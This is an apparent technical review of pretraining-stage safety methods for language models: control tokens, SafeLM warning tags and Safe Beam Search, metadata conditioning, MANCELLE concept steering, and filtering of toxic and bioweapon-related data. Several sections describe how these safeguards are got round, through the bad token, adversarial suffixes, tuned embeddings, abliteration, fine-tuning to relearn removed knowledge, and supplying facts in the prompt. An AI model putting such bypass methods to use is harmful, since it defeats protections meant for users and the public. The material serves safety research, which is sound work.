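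The closest comparison was with Pythia, an older model that they had fine-tuned to follow such instructions. It kept 85% after the same attack, a modest gap. The gap was much wider when they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which undid 21 of 47 steered concepts in Pythia and 2 of 37 in their own model. But Pythia was trained on these instructions only after pretraining, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of the extra channel from the benefit of starting early. It also doesn't include a model pretrained with good and bad tokens in its text. Changing the network's internal activations directly weakened their method's control about as much as it weakened the other methods.

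### The bad token as a handle

A model that can write after the good token can also write after the bad one. In the invented corpus, the probability of the insult then rises from 2% to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.05} = 36\%.$$

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses their toxic label instead of the non-toxic one will get toxic text. Rallio (2023) presents a similar capability as a feature in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, an article from LAION, an organisation that releases open datasets and models. One of the article's demonstrations uses labels to make the same model either a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot.

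How effectively the bad token elicits toxic text depends on the threshold for labelling a segment bad. If 5% of segments are bad, the token picks out a small, mostly toxic group. If the cutoff is so strict that 95% are bad, the group includes most of the ordinary web, and conditioning on the token can make no passage more than about 5% likelier than it was in the corpus. A strict threshold therefore makes the token less useful for eliciting toxic text, but it also narrows the range of text labelled good. Using several grades of bad would have the opposite effect, because an attacker could request the worst grade specifically.

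If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can fairly easily prevent this by adding the good token to each request and stripping control tokens from whatever users type. Special tokens have an advantage here over labels in plain English, which a user can simply write out. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) proposes random strings as labels for good answers, bad answers and refusals. The server inserts them into the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and users never see them. That method adds the labels in fine-tuning, but the same precaution would work for labels from pretraining.

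Released weights are harder to protect because the person running the model controls everything that goes into it. The developer could delete the bad token's embedding before release, but the rest of the network would still contain what it learned from the bad text. With some effort, an attacker could find another input with the same effect or restore the behaviour by fine-tuning. A standard model has also learned from the bad text and writes the insult in 2% of its segments without a special token, so the bad token mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach.

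Recent evidence suggests that leaving a token out of the input does not fully prevent the behaviour attached to it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a context in which an AI may misbehave. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents explaining the token's meaning. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

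The model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had never read the explanations. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The label confined much of the behaviour, but a good deal still appeared without the token, and more appeared when prompts resembled those used in the fine-tuning. The benefit did not reliably carry over to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. This was a single label introduced shortly before post-training. A pair of tokens used throughout pretraining might confine the behaviour better, but nobody has shown that it does.

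### Text without labels

A model trained with control tokens might handle text without them badly, and almost everything it reads in use will lack them unless the developer adds them. The model doesn't seem to lose ability, though. Prabhumoye and colleagues left about 65% of their training passages unlabelled in the version that worked best, and ran their standard benchmarks without labels. Accuracy was as good as with ordinary pretraining, and 0.7% better in their largest model, which had 8.3 billion parameters.

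Most of the improvement in behaviour, however, depends on including the label at generation. In the same experiments, adding the non-toxic label at this stage increased the reduction in toxicity by 54 percentage points. Without a label, even a model that has learned to separate good text from bad may produce either, depending on the prompt.

The developer has to supply the good token whenever the model generates text and keep using it in later stages of training. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own unlabelled documents could easily end up with something close to an ordinary model. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which helps the model handle text without labels but doesn't train it to favour good text when the token is missing.

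### Use by developers

Google's PaLM 2 (2023) is the main example of a large developer using control tokens. Google tagged part of the model's training corpus. According to *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), an audit of language models, PaLM 2's technical report says that training used scores from Perspective API.

Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA labelled only part of their corpus. They cut it into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. Only 4.1% of passages scored 0.5 or more, and 90% of those received a toxic label. Passages below 0.1 could receive a non-toxic label, and those in between received none. In the most successful version, the labels were short English sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post."

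They then varied how many passages got the non-toxic label, from 3.8% of the corpus to 17.3% and 31.1%. Average results across toxicity, language and bias-detection tests improved at each step, and they did not look for the point where improvement stops. But with the numerical labels, 17.3% worked better than 31.1%. A developer can therefore leave most of the corpus untagged, but the best share to tag seems to depend on the kind of label. Partial tagging also saves less work than it might seem to, because the scorer still has to score a passage to determine its label.

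The best version of the method lowered the probability of a toxic continuation by an average of 61% across four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and by 69.5% in the 8.3-billion-parameter model. Replacing toxic passages with clean ones lowered it by less than 20% in that largest model. Perspective API supplied both the labels and the final scores, so its errors can't be detected from these figures. Korbak and colleagues' misalignment score has the same limitation.

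LAION's project had broader aims than safety. Rallio wanted to put descriptive tags and a short synopsis before each training text, much as fan-fiction sites tag their stories, so that users could choose the kind of text they get. A fine-tuned 20-billion-parameter model wrote the tags after reading about 2,000 words of a document. Rallio argued that auditors and users can read such tags, whereas the reward models behind most chatbots are secret. LAION released tagged versions of three existing models. The two smaller ones, with three and seven billion parameters, were trained on about two million tagged examples of 2,048 tokens each, or roughly four billion tokens. Despite the name "conditional pretraining", the labels were therefore added late, to models that had already been pretrained. The article demonstrates the method but reports no measurements.

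No large developer appears to have reported in 2025 or 2026 that it used good and bad preference tokens to pretrain a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that nobody does, since companies publish little about how they prepare their training data. Academic work has continued, including the harm tags in SafeLM. Other researchers pursue the same aim with different methods. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes the control tokens of 2023 as an early success, but uses a second model to judge text during pretraining.

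The closest recent example from a developer again comes from NVIDIA, and it concerns competence rather than harm. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade documents for qualities such as expertise, factual accuracy and writing style. They put one of five labels, from low to high, before each graded document and pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch. Only the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data, received labels. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2. The score on one science benchmark fell by two points.

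Cui and colleagues also tried the labels as prompts for the ordinary model, which made the comparison fair in one important respect. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, the advantage nearly vanished when they left out the label at generation, much as it did for toxicity. The model trained from scratch was about sixty times the size of Korbak and colleagues', so conditioning on labels does work at a larger scale. Benchmarks of mathematics and code cannot show whether good and bad tokens would suppress harmful text as well at that size.

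## Harm tags and richer conditioning signals

Maini and colleagues tested a label for harm in general on SafeLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as the 2023 models. They changed where the label goes in the training text and how it influences the model's output.

### A warning token inside unsafe text

Conditional training puts a good or bad token in front of each segment. SafeLM uses a single token, which warns of potentially unsafe content, and leaves safe text unmarked. Maini and colleagues insert it at random positions in text that their scorer rated unsafe, at a rate of 5% of the sequence length, so an unsafe passage of 2,000 tokens contains about 100 warnings. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (the share of adversarial requests that draw a harmful answer).

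During training, the model learns to predict the warning along with ordinary words. Let $\tau$ be the warning token and $y$ the text so far. A perfectly fitted model gives the warning a probability of about

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid y) \approx 0.05 \cdot P(\text{unsafe} \mid y).$$

If 40% of similar beginnings turn out to be unsafe, the warning has a probability of 2%. The language model therefore also works as a harm classifier for unfinished sentences.

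The absence of warnings is also evidence that a text is safe. In unsafe training text, the chance of 100 tokens in a row without a warning is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If the wording of a text gives even odds that it is unsafe, a perfectly fitted model would lower that probability to about 0.6% after 100 tokens without a warning. So if the decoder never writes a warning, the absence gradually comes to work like the good token, without the user adding anything to the prompt. A real network will only approximate this calculation.

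### One step of Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues use the warning's probability to steer generation. They start from beam search, a standard way to generate text that keeps several unfinished versions, called beams, and extends them one token at a time. Their variant, Safe Beam Search, takes the following steps for each new token, with $k$ beams:

1. Extend each beam with each of its $N$ most probable next tokens, which gives $k \times N$ candidates.
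2. Compute the probability of each candidate as a whole.
3. Run the model on each candidate to find the probability that a warning would come next.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest warning probability.
5. Keep the $k$ most probable of the remaining candidates as the new beams.

In this invented example, the two beams are "My neighbour is a", with probability 0.30, and "My neighbour is so", with probability 0.20. Each beam has three candidate next tokens.

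| Candidate | Next token | Whole text | Warning next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … is a complete | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.5% | Discarded |
| … is a retired | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.1% | Kept |
| … is a nurse | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05% | Less probable |
| … is so stupid | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.0% | Discarded |
| … is so loud | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.6% | Discarded |
| … is so kind | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2% | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would have continued with "a complete" and "so stupid", the two most probable candidates. "A complete" is harmless on its own, but the words likely to follow it are not, and the warning probability reflects this one token before they appear.

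The example also shows a weakness of discarding a fixed half. "So loud" is acceptable to write about a neighbour, but it is discarded because three other candidates looked safer. The search discards half of its candidates even on a harmless topic, and in a dangerous context it keeps half even if all are bad. A fixed cutoff would avoid this, but it would be hard to set because a long text without warnings lowers the warning's probability for every candidate. Safe Beam Search avoids that difficulty because it uses only the order of the candidates, which this drift does not change for candidates of the same length.

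Safe Beam Search also needs more computation. Ordinary beam search runs the model on $k$ texts per step, while Safe Beam Search runs it on all $k \times N$ candidates, which is six texts instead of two in the example.

### What the tags add to SafeLM

The tags are the last part of a larger recipe. Maini and colleagues first used their scorer to filter 600 billion tokens. They then had the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrite text with scores from 1 to 3 in a safer form, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, which produced more than 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. They turned text with a score of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into articles of moral education.

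To measure the effect of each part, Maini and colleagues trained models on successively richer data, then tuned all of them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The models looked about equally safe after this tuning, so the team fine-tuned them again on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless. The attack success rates below were measured after that last step.

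| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rephrased text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | n/a |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + warning tags | about 8% | n/a |

Training only on the safest text made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns. The rewritten data more than offset the added vulnerability, and the tags then cut the attack success rate by more than half.

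That last step changed several things at once, however. The tagged model was also trained on some tagged answers during instruction tuning, and only a model that has learned the tag can use Safe Beam Search. Since the tag marks unsafe text, adding it presumably also meant returning some of the filtered-out text to the corpus. The tags in the pretraining data may therefore account for only part of the 12 points.

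Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the warning only in instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. The attack success rate was then about 30%, almost four times as high as with tags from pretraining. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of starting early, because the model tagged from pretraining also appears to have had the rephrased text, refusals and moral education. Early tagging still helped more when each model was compared with a matching one without tags. It lowered the rate by 60%, from 20.0% to about 8%, while late tagging lowered it by less than a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%.

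There is less evidence on side effects. The benchmark average hardly changed as the data became richer, but those figures don't cover the tags. Despite the stable average, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 7.0% with raw text to 4.7% with refusals and moral education. Both scores are so low that the difference may mean little.

To test for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests on touchy subjects and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. They conclude that safety pretraining does not seem to make the model less helpful, yet their introduction mentions modest effects on helpfulness through over-refusal. Neither statement separates the effect of the tags from that of the rest of safety pretraining. Developers therefore have reasonable evidence that the tags improve safety but little evidence about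 how they affect helpfulness.

Safety training can also fail when somebody edits the model itself. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested the released SafeLM versions after an edit aimed at the internal direction behind refusals. The version trained with the full recipe kept most of its refusals, and adding tags to the rephrased data helped. They used only 50 harmful requests per model, so small differences between versions mean little. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile option, but none of the SafeLM versions they tested had refusals as its only safety measure. One of the researchers had also worked on SafeLM.

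### Web addresses as labels

Adding harm tags requires scoring the whole corpus, but a web page's address already indicates something about its content. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* uses this information in a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with its source domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10% is a cooldown on the same kind of text without the domains.

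The loss covers only the document's own tokens, because training the model to predict the address slightly hurt its results in early tests. SafeLM has to include the warning in the loss, because Safe Beam Search depends on the model predicting it.

The cooldown deals with a problem that control tokens also have, since most text the model processes in use has no label. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with addresses throughout did badly without them, scoring 28.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 42.7% for ordinary pretraining. A model trained with the cooldown scored 44.1%. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled for a similar reason, and MeCo's results suggest that a short unlabelled stretch at the end of training is a good alternative.

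MeCo is mainly meant to make pretraining more efficient. After 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model averaged 56.7% over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's score. The advantage appeared in all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to eight billion parameters, with one training run for each setting.

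The effect on harmful output is a by-product, but the test closely followed the 2023 toxicity experiment, using 4,096 samples from each model and Detoxify to score them. Starting the text with en.wikipedia.org made toxic output several times less likely than with ordinary generation, even though the cooldown data contained no addresses. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a model that works without labels and a label that still works when needed.

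A web address is a crude proxy for a preference, though. Conditioning on Wikipedia's address steers the model toward everything that distinguishes Wikipedia from the rest of the web, including its subjects and tone, and an encyclopedia entry about a river is unlikely to contain insults. The measurement therefore cannot show whether the model would stay polite in a heated conversation. It also covers only one preference. Scrubadub, which counts every name as personal data, would give the same text a bad score.

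Putting a web address in front of a question can raise or lower the model's accuracy, and the address need not be real. A trivia site's address raised accuracy on a test of common sense from 54.7% to 60.9%, while 4chan's lowered it to 53.6%. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved results on tests of common knowledge. The wording of the addresses does not seem to matter for the gain in training efficiency, because scrambled addresses worked too. That gain comes mostly from showing the model which documents belong together. But a newly invented address can only be useful if the model has learned something from the words in the real ones.

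### From two labels to 844

Castillo and colleagues took this approach further by giving their three-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, hundreds of general labels for what a passage is about. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder.

A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to untangle them. In its simplest form, it turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $a$, then reconstructs $h$ from that list:

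$$a = \max(0,\, W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = V a + d$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $V$ and $d$ so that $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$ while nearly all entries of $a$ are zero. Each entry of $a$ is called a feature. Since only a few can be active at once, many features track something recognisable, such as legal language or cooking instructions.

Castillo and colleagues took an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features for Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They dropped features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, which left 16,261. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to assess interpretability, and agreed with about 80% of the 150 assessments they checked by hand. They then merged features with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the corpus, ending up with 844 labels that represent 7,208 of the original features.

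Running each segment through Gemma on its own shows which of the 844 labels are active. Each training signal contains a random number of labels, up to 48 present in the segment and up to 48 absent from it. The model therefore trains on both short and long descriptions, and learns what it means for a label to be absent.

The signal goes into a separate network, the encoder, instead of into the text. The encoder passes its output to every layer of the decoder, which generates the text. The decoder sends nothing back, so words in the prompt cannot change how the encoder represents the signal.

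### The loss, and why to splice documents

Let $f^i$ be the signal for segment $x^i$ and $N$ the number of tokens in the document. The main loss is ordinary next-token prediction with the signals as additional input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid x^{<i},\, x^i_{<j},\, f^{\le i}\right)$$

A second loss trains the model to predict which labels will be active in the next segment. With $b^{i}_m$ equal to 1 if label $m$ is active in segment $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{b}^{i}_m$ the predicted probability, and $M = 844$, it is

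$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = -\frac{1}{(|x|-1)M} \sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[ b^i_m \log \hat{b}^i_m + (1 - b^i_m) \log\left(1 - \hat{b}^i_m\right) \right].$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$. The second term is necessary because there is no finished segment to take labels from during generation, so the model predicts labels for its next segment and then writes to match them. A user can steer the model by blending these predictions with the labels of the desired concept.

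During training, the signal comes from the text the model has to predict, so it reveals some information about that text. Castillo and colleagues show that the signal can lower the loss per segment by at most the conditional mutual information $I(Y; F \mid C)$, which is how much the signal $F$ reveals about the segment $Y$ beyond what the context $C$ already reveals. If the context already reveals the topic, the signal adds little, and training does little to make the model depend on it.

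They therefore make the context less reliable by splicing documents. They cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffle the continuations among the cuts, so a recipe may continue as an article about taxes. Only the signal indicates the change of subject in advance. At these cuts, the labels for absent content are those that the original continuation would have activated most strongly relative to the new one.

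A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the next segment has one of two equally common topics, and the context points to the right one 95% of the time. Knowing the topic is then worth

$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}.$$

If 15% of continuations are random, the context is right in only $0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.5 \approx 88\%$ of cases, and the value of the signal rises to 0.36 nats. In practice, splicing helped less than this might suggest. In models with about 400 million parameters, it made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting but barely changed fluency, benchmark results or resistance to adversarial prompts.

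### Steering under attack

In most of their tests, Castillo and colleagues steered the model toward a concept while it answered unrelated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, and separately for fluency and relevance. Its concept scores matched human raters' scores exactly in 60% of cases, about as often as the raters' scores matched one another (54%).

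MANCELLE received each concept as either a set of examples or a one-sentence description. Two stronger models, Qwen 2.5 and SmolLM3, received an instruction in the prompt. So did two versions of Pythia fine-tuned for the study on steered conversations, one with instructions in sentences and one with lists of attributes.

The table gives the concept score before an attack and the share of it that remained afterwards. In the first attack, a language model wrote suffixes for the prompt. In the second, the attacker added four artificial tokens and tuned their embeddings directly, which requires access to the weights.

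| Model and steering method | Score before the suffix attack | Kept after written suffixes | Kept after tuned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE, examples | 1.33 | 92% | 81% |
| MANCELLE, description | 1.16 | 88% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5, prompt | 1.24 | 26% | 45% |
| SmolLM3, prompt | 1.22 | 19% | 34% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on instructions | 1.66 | 85% | 33% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on attributes | 1.26 | 73% | 36% |

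Before any attack, MANCELLE followed the concepts about as well as the two stronger models, though it had trained on 500 billion tokens and they had each trained on more than 10 trillion. Its advantage appeared under attack. The fine-tuned Pythia started so high that it still scored above MANCELLE after the written suffixes (1.41 against 1.23), but it fell well below MANCELLE after the tuned tokens (0.56 against 1.06). It also fell below MANCELLE when the attacker was trained by reinforcement learning and could only write text. That attacker cut Pythia's score from 1.65 to 1.14 and MANCELLE's only from 1.38 to 1.33.

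The separate channel protects only against attacks made through the text. MANCELLE's tokens also feed extra numbers directly into 14 of its layers, and the 81% in the table comes from an attack that could not set those numbers freely. When Castillo and colleagues allowed the attack to do so, only 28% of the concept score remained. Subtracting a concept from the model's activations during generation removed up to 39% of the concept score with little loss of fluency.

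### The matched control and the cost in ability

Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM3 differ from MANCELLE in many ways besides the control channel. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained a smaller MANCELLE with 412 million parameters and compared it with an ordinary model of 399 million, using the same source documents and post-training for both. The best method that left the ordinary model's text readable reached a concept score of 0.93, while the small MANCELLE reached 1.51. After attacks through the input, MANCELLE scored between 1.25 and 1.50 and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

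This is the strongest evidence that the recipe itself works and that different data doesn't explain the results at three billion parameters. Like the comparison with Pythia, it doesn't separate the benefit of the channel from the benefit of starting early, because the control never saw labels during pretraining.

The comparison with the control also shows a drop in ability that is less visible in the larger models. On a composite of benchmarks where 0 means guessing, MANCELLE-3B scored 0.317 and the fine-tuned Pythia 0.338, the slight drop that Castillo and colleagues attribute to repeated data. At 400 million parameters, MANCELLE scored 0.154 and the control 0.221, although both trained on the same documents for the same number of steps, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The encoder takes up parameters that an ordinary model can use to predict text, but a second control,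 with MANCELLE's decoder but no encoder, still scored 0.213 with only 286 million parameters. At this size, then, the control channel seems to have reduced ability, and nobody has tested whether the reduction is smaller in larger models.

### Control over concepts and control over harm

All of these scores measure whether a concept appears in the answer, and the concepts are mostly neutral, such as rental services, loans and mortgages, and connections in electrical circuits. Castillo and colleagues did not test whether MANCELLE insults people or helps with harmful requests, so its results cannot be compared with SafeLM's attack success rates. A channel that keeps a model on the subject of mortgages under attack might keep it away from abuse just as reliably, but whoever controls the channel could also use it to keep the model on the subject of abuse.

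Preventing harm mostly means steering a model away from something. In a separate test of this, again with general concepts, reversing the signal for a concept worked best and reduced fluency less than the other methods did. Describing in a sentence what the model should avoid made it write about the unwanted concept more, because the part of the system that converts descriptions into labels picked up the concept and largely missed the negation. An operator who typed "no threats of violence" could therefore get more such threats.

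Another obstacle is that MANCELLE learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that probably contains little of the abuse a safety label would have to describe. Castillo and colleagues selected the 844 labels for how well they cover that corpus, so a developer who wanted to suppress threats or slurs might find no label that fits them closely.

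## Filtering: removing text that scores badly

A developer who has scored the corpus can also delete the text that scores badly and train on the rest in the ordinary way. This adds no labels to the text, and people who use the finished model don't have to do anything differently. Korbak and colleagues write the method as maximum likelihood training in which bad documents count for nothing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} R(x^i) > t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

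The formula averages a document's segment scores and compares the average with the threshold $t$. A document whose average is below $t$ adds zero to the total, so in practice the developer leaves it out of the training data.

Korbak and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 3.32 billion training tokens. Because filtering shrinks the corpus, the filtered model could only reach that budget by training on the remaining documents more than once. If the original corpus is as large as the budget and the filter keeps a share $q$ of it, the model trains on each remaining document $1/q$ times on average, or twice if the filter keeps half. This repetition makes memorisation more likely, but a developer with spare text can avoid it by adding new documents.

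### The cost of deleting text

If a developer removed every flagged segment from the invented corpus, a perfectly fitted model would write the insult in about 0.21% of its segments, the same rate as after the good token. The filtered model also needs no label at generation and has no bad token that an attacker could use.

However, the filtered model learns nothing from the flagged text, whereas a model with control tokens still trains on it. The filtered model also trains on few hostile prompts. In the hostile thread from the earlier example, a perfectly fitted model with control tokens wrote the insult 7.5% of the time. There is no equivalent figure for the filtered model, because the filter has cut the hostile segments out of such threads. Its output there depends on how it generalises from politer text.

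Deleting whole documents removes far more text. The strict toxicity threshold of 2023 applies to a document's average sentence score, so an article of 40 sentences fails if one scores a little over 0.03, even if the rest score zero. The filter then deletes all 40. One quoted threat that scores 0.9 raises the article's average to almost 29 times the threshold.

If 5% of all sentences were toxic and they occurred at random, $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, of 40-sentence articles would contain none. The filter would then delete 87% of the articles to remove 5% of the sentences, and training would have to repeat the remaining text almost eight times to use up its budget. Real toxic sentences cluster in the same documents, so the filter deletes a much smaller share of articles. Filtering was still one of the more effective methods of 2023 at reducing unwanted text, so the waste is more a reason to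 filter more finely than to stop filtering.

### Toxicity, and what a model must recognise

A model trained on little toxic text may be worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, studied how the age, sources and filtering of pretraining data affect the resulting model. They conclude that developers may have to choose between a model that identifies toxicity better and one that generates less of it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of these data choices but did not eliminate them. According to Li and colleagues, the toxicity filters in that study also lowered performance in most areas of question answering.

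Li and colleagues tested the reverse of filtering by adding toxic text to a clean corpus. They ran training twice at each of six doses of 4chan data, from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The amount of clean text was fixed, so any harm had to come from the toxic text, but the models with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. As the dose increased, the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity, and moderate doses slightly improved their general knowledge.

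Their explanation for why toxic data helps with later corrections concerns how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of the concept, scaled to length 1. The measure is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. With an overlap of 0.8, pushing the network ten units away from toxicity also pushes it eight units along some other direction, which might stand for slang or for anger. The correction then damages text that has nothing wrong with it.

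Li and colleagues first tested this on a toy network that represented twelve features in four internal dimensions. Twelve directions in four dimensions have an overlap of $\sqrt{(12-4)/(11 \cdot 4)} \approx 0.43$ even when spread as evenly as possible, and the overlap in the trained network was typically around 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more, but adding examples of them brought their overlap down toward that of the other features. By analogy, a corpus with hardly any toxic text should leave toxicity badly entangled with other concepts.

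The evidence from the one-billion-parameter models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of individual attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model. But the 4chan model had more heads with highly accurate classifiers, and the correction they tried next uses only the best heads. This correction, called inference-time intervention or steering, shifts the activity of 30 chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text.

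The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on one of the two sets of prompts. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean | Loss, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
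| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model trained partly on 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and the weak steering did much less damage. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, but stayed below the clean model's. Nobody knows whether the best proportion would be the same for a larger model or corpus.

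The benefit was large for steering and direct preference optimisation but small for supervised fine-tuning, which brought the clean model to 39.3 and the 4chan model to 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests followed by optimised suffixes. Without steering, about 80% of the attacks succeeded against each model. With strong steering, the success rate was 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That gap could be due to chance, since there were only 200 requests.

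For a developer deciding whether to filter, the experiment's main limitation is that it used extreme corpora. The clean corpus was C4, whose makers had already removed pages with blocked words, and the toxic corpus was almost entirely abuse. The experiment shows that having almost no toxic text can be worse than having 10%, but an ordinary unfiltered web corpus lies between the two. SafeLM provides some support from realistic web data, since training only on its safest text made the model easier to attack. Together, these results are a good reason not to assume that a stricter toxicity filter will produce a safer assistant. This conclusion does not cover a base model that people will use without any correction.

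### Dangerous knowledge

Filtering has a better record when the aim is to keep particular knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured the knowledge with public exam questions on dual-use biology, which are a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not very dangerous themselves.

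The filter works in two steps. First, a program searches each document for terms that a language model compiled from papers on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Because the classifier processes only a small part of the corpus, this step took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used for training.

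O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the last 50 billion for midtraining. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A milder version used the classifier in midtraining and removed only 5.0% of the documents at that stage. By the classifier's standard, nearly half of the midtraining documents caught by the word list were harmless. The filtered models trained on their remaining text slightly more than once to reach the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one.

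Measuring what the models did not know was difficult, because picking the longest answer gets 46% of the four-option exam questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options side by side, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but somewhat above models that had received circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles the network's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

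#### Resistance to fine-tuning

The main advantage of filtering is that the removed knowledge is hard to restore. Anybody who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, and the models still resisted relearning it. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training defences could withstand.

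Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This fits the view that post-training mostly hides what a model knows. A little fine-tuning can uncover hidden knowledge, but a model that never acquired it has to learn it from the attacker's data.

But the attack was small, using less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that the exam questions and papers they used cost their makers more than $200,000. It is unknown how much an attacker would need to spend on truly dangerous material.

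#### Information in the prompt

Filtering does not prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could still read and apply facts that they lacked.

This matters for models that can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the information directly. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts and more resistant to several other attacks. None of the combinations resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

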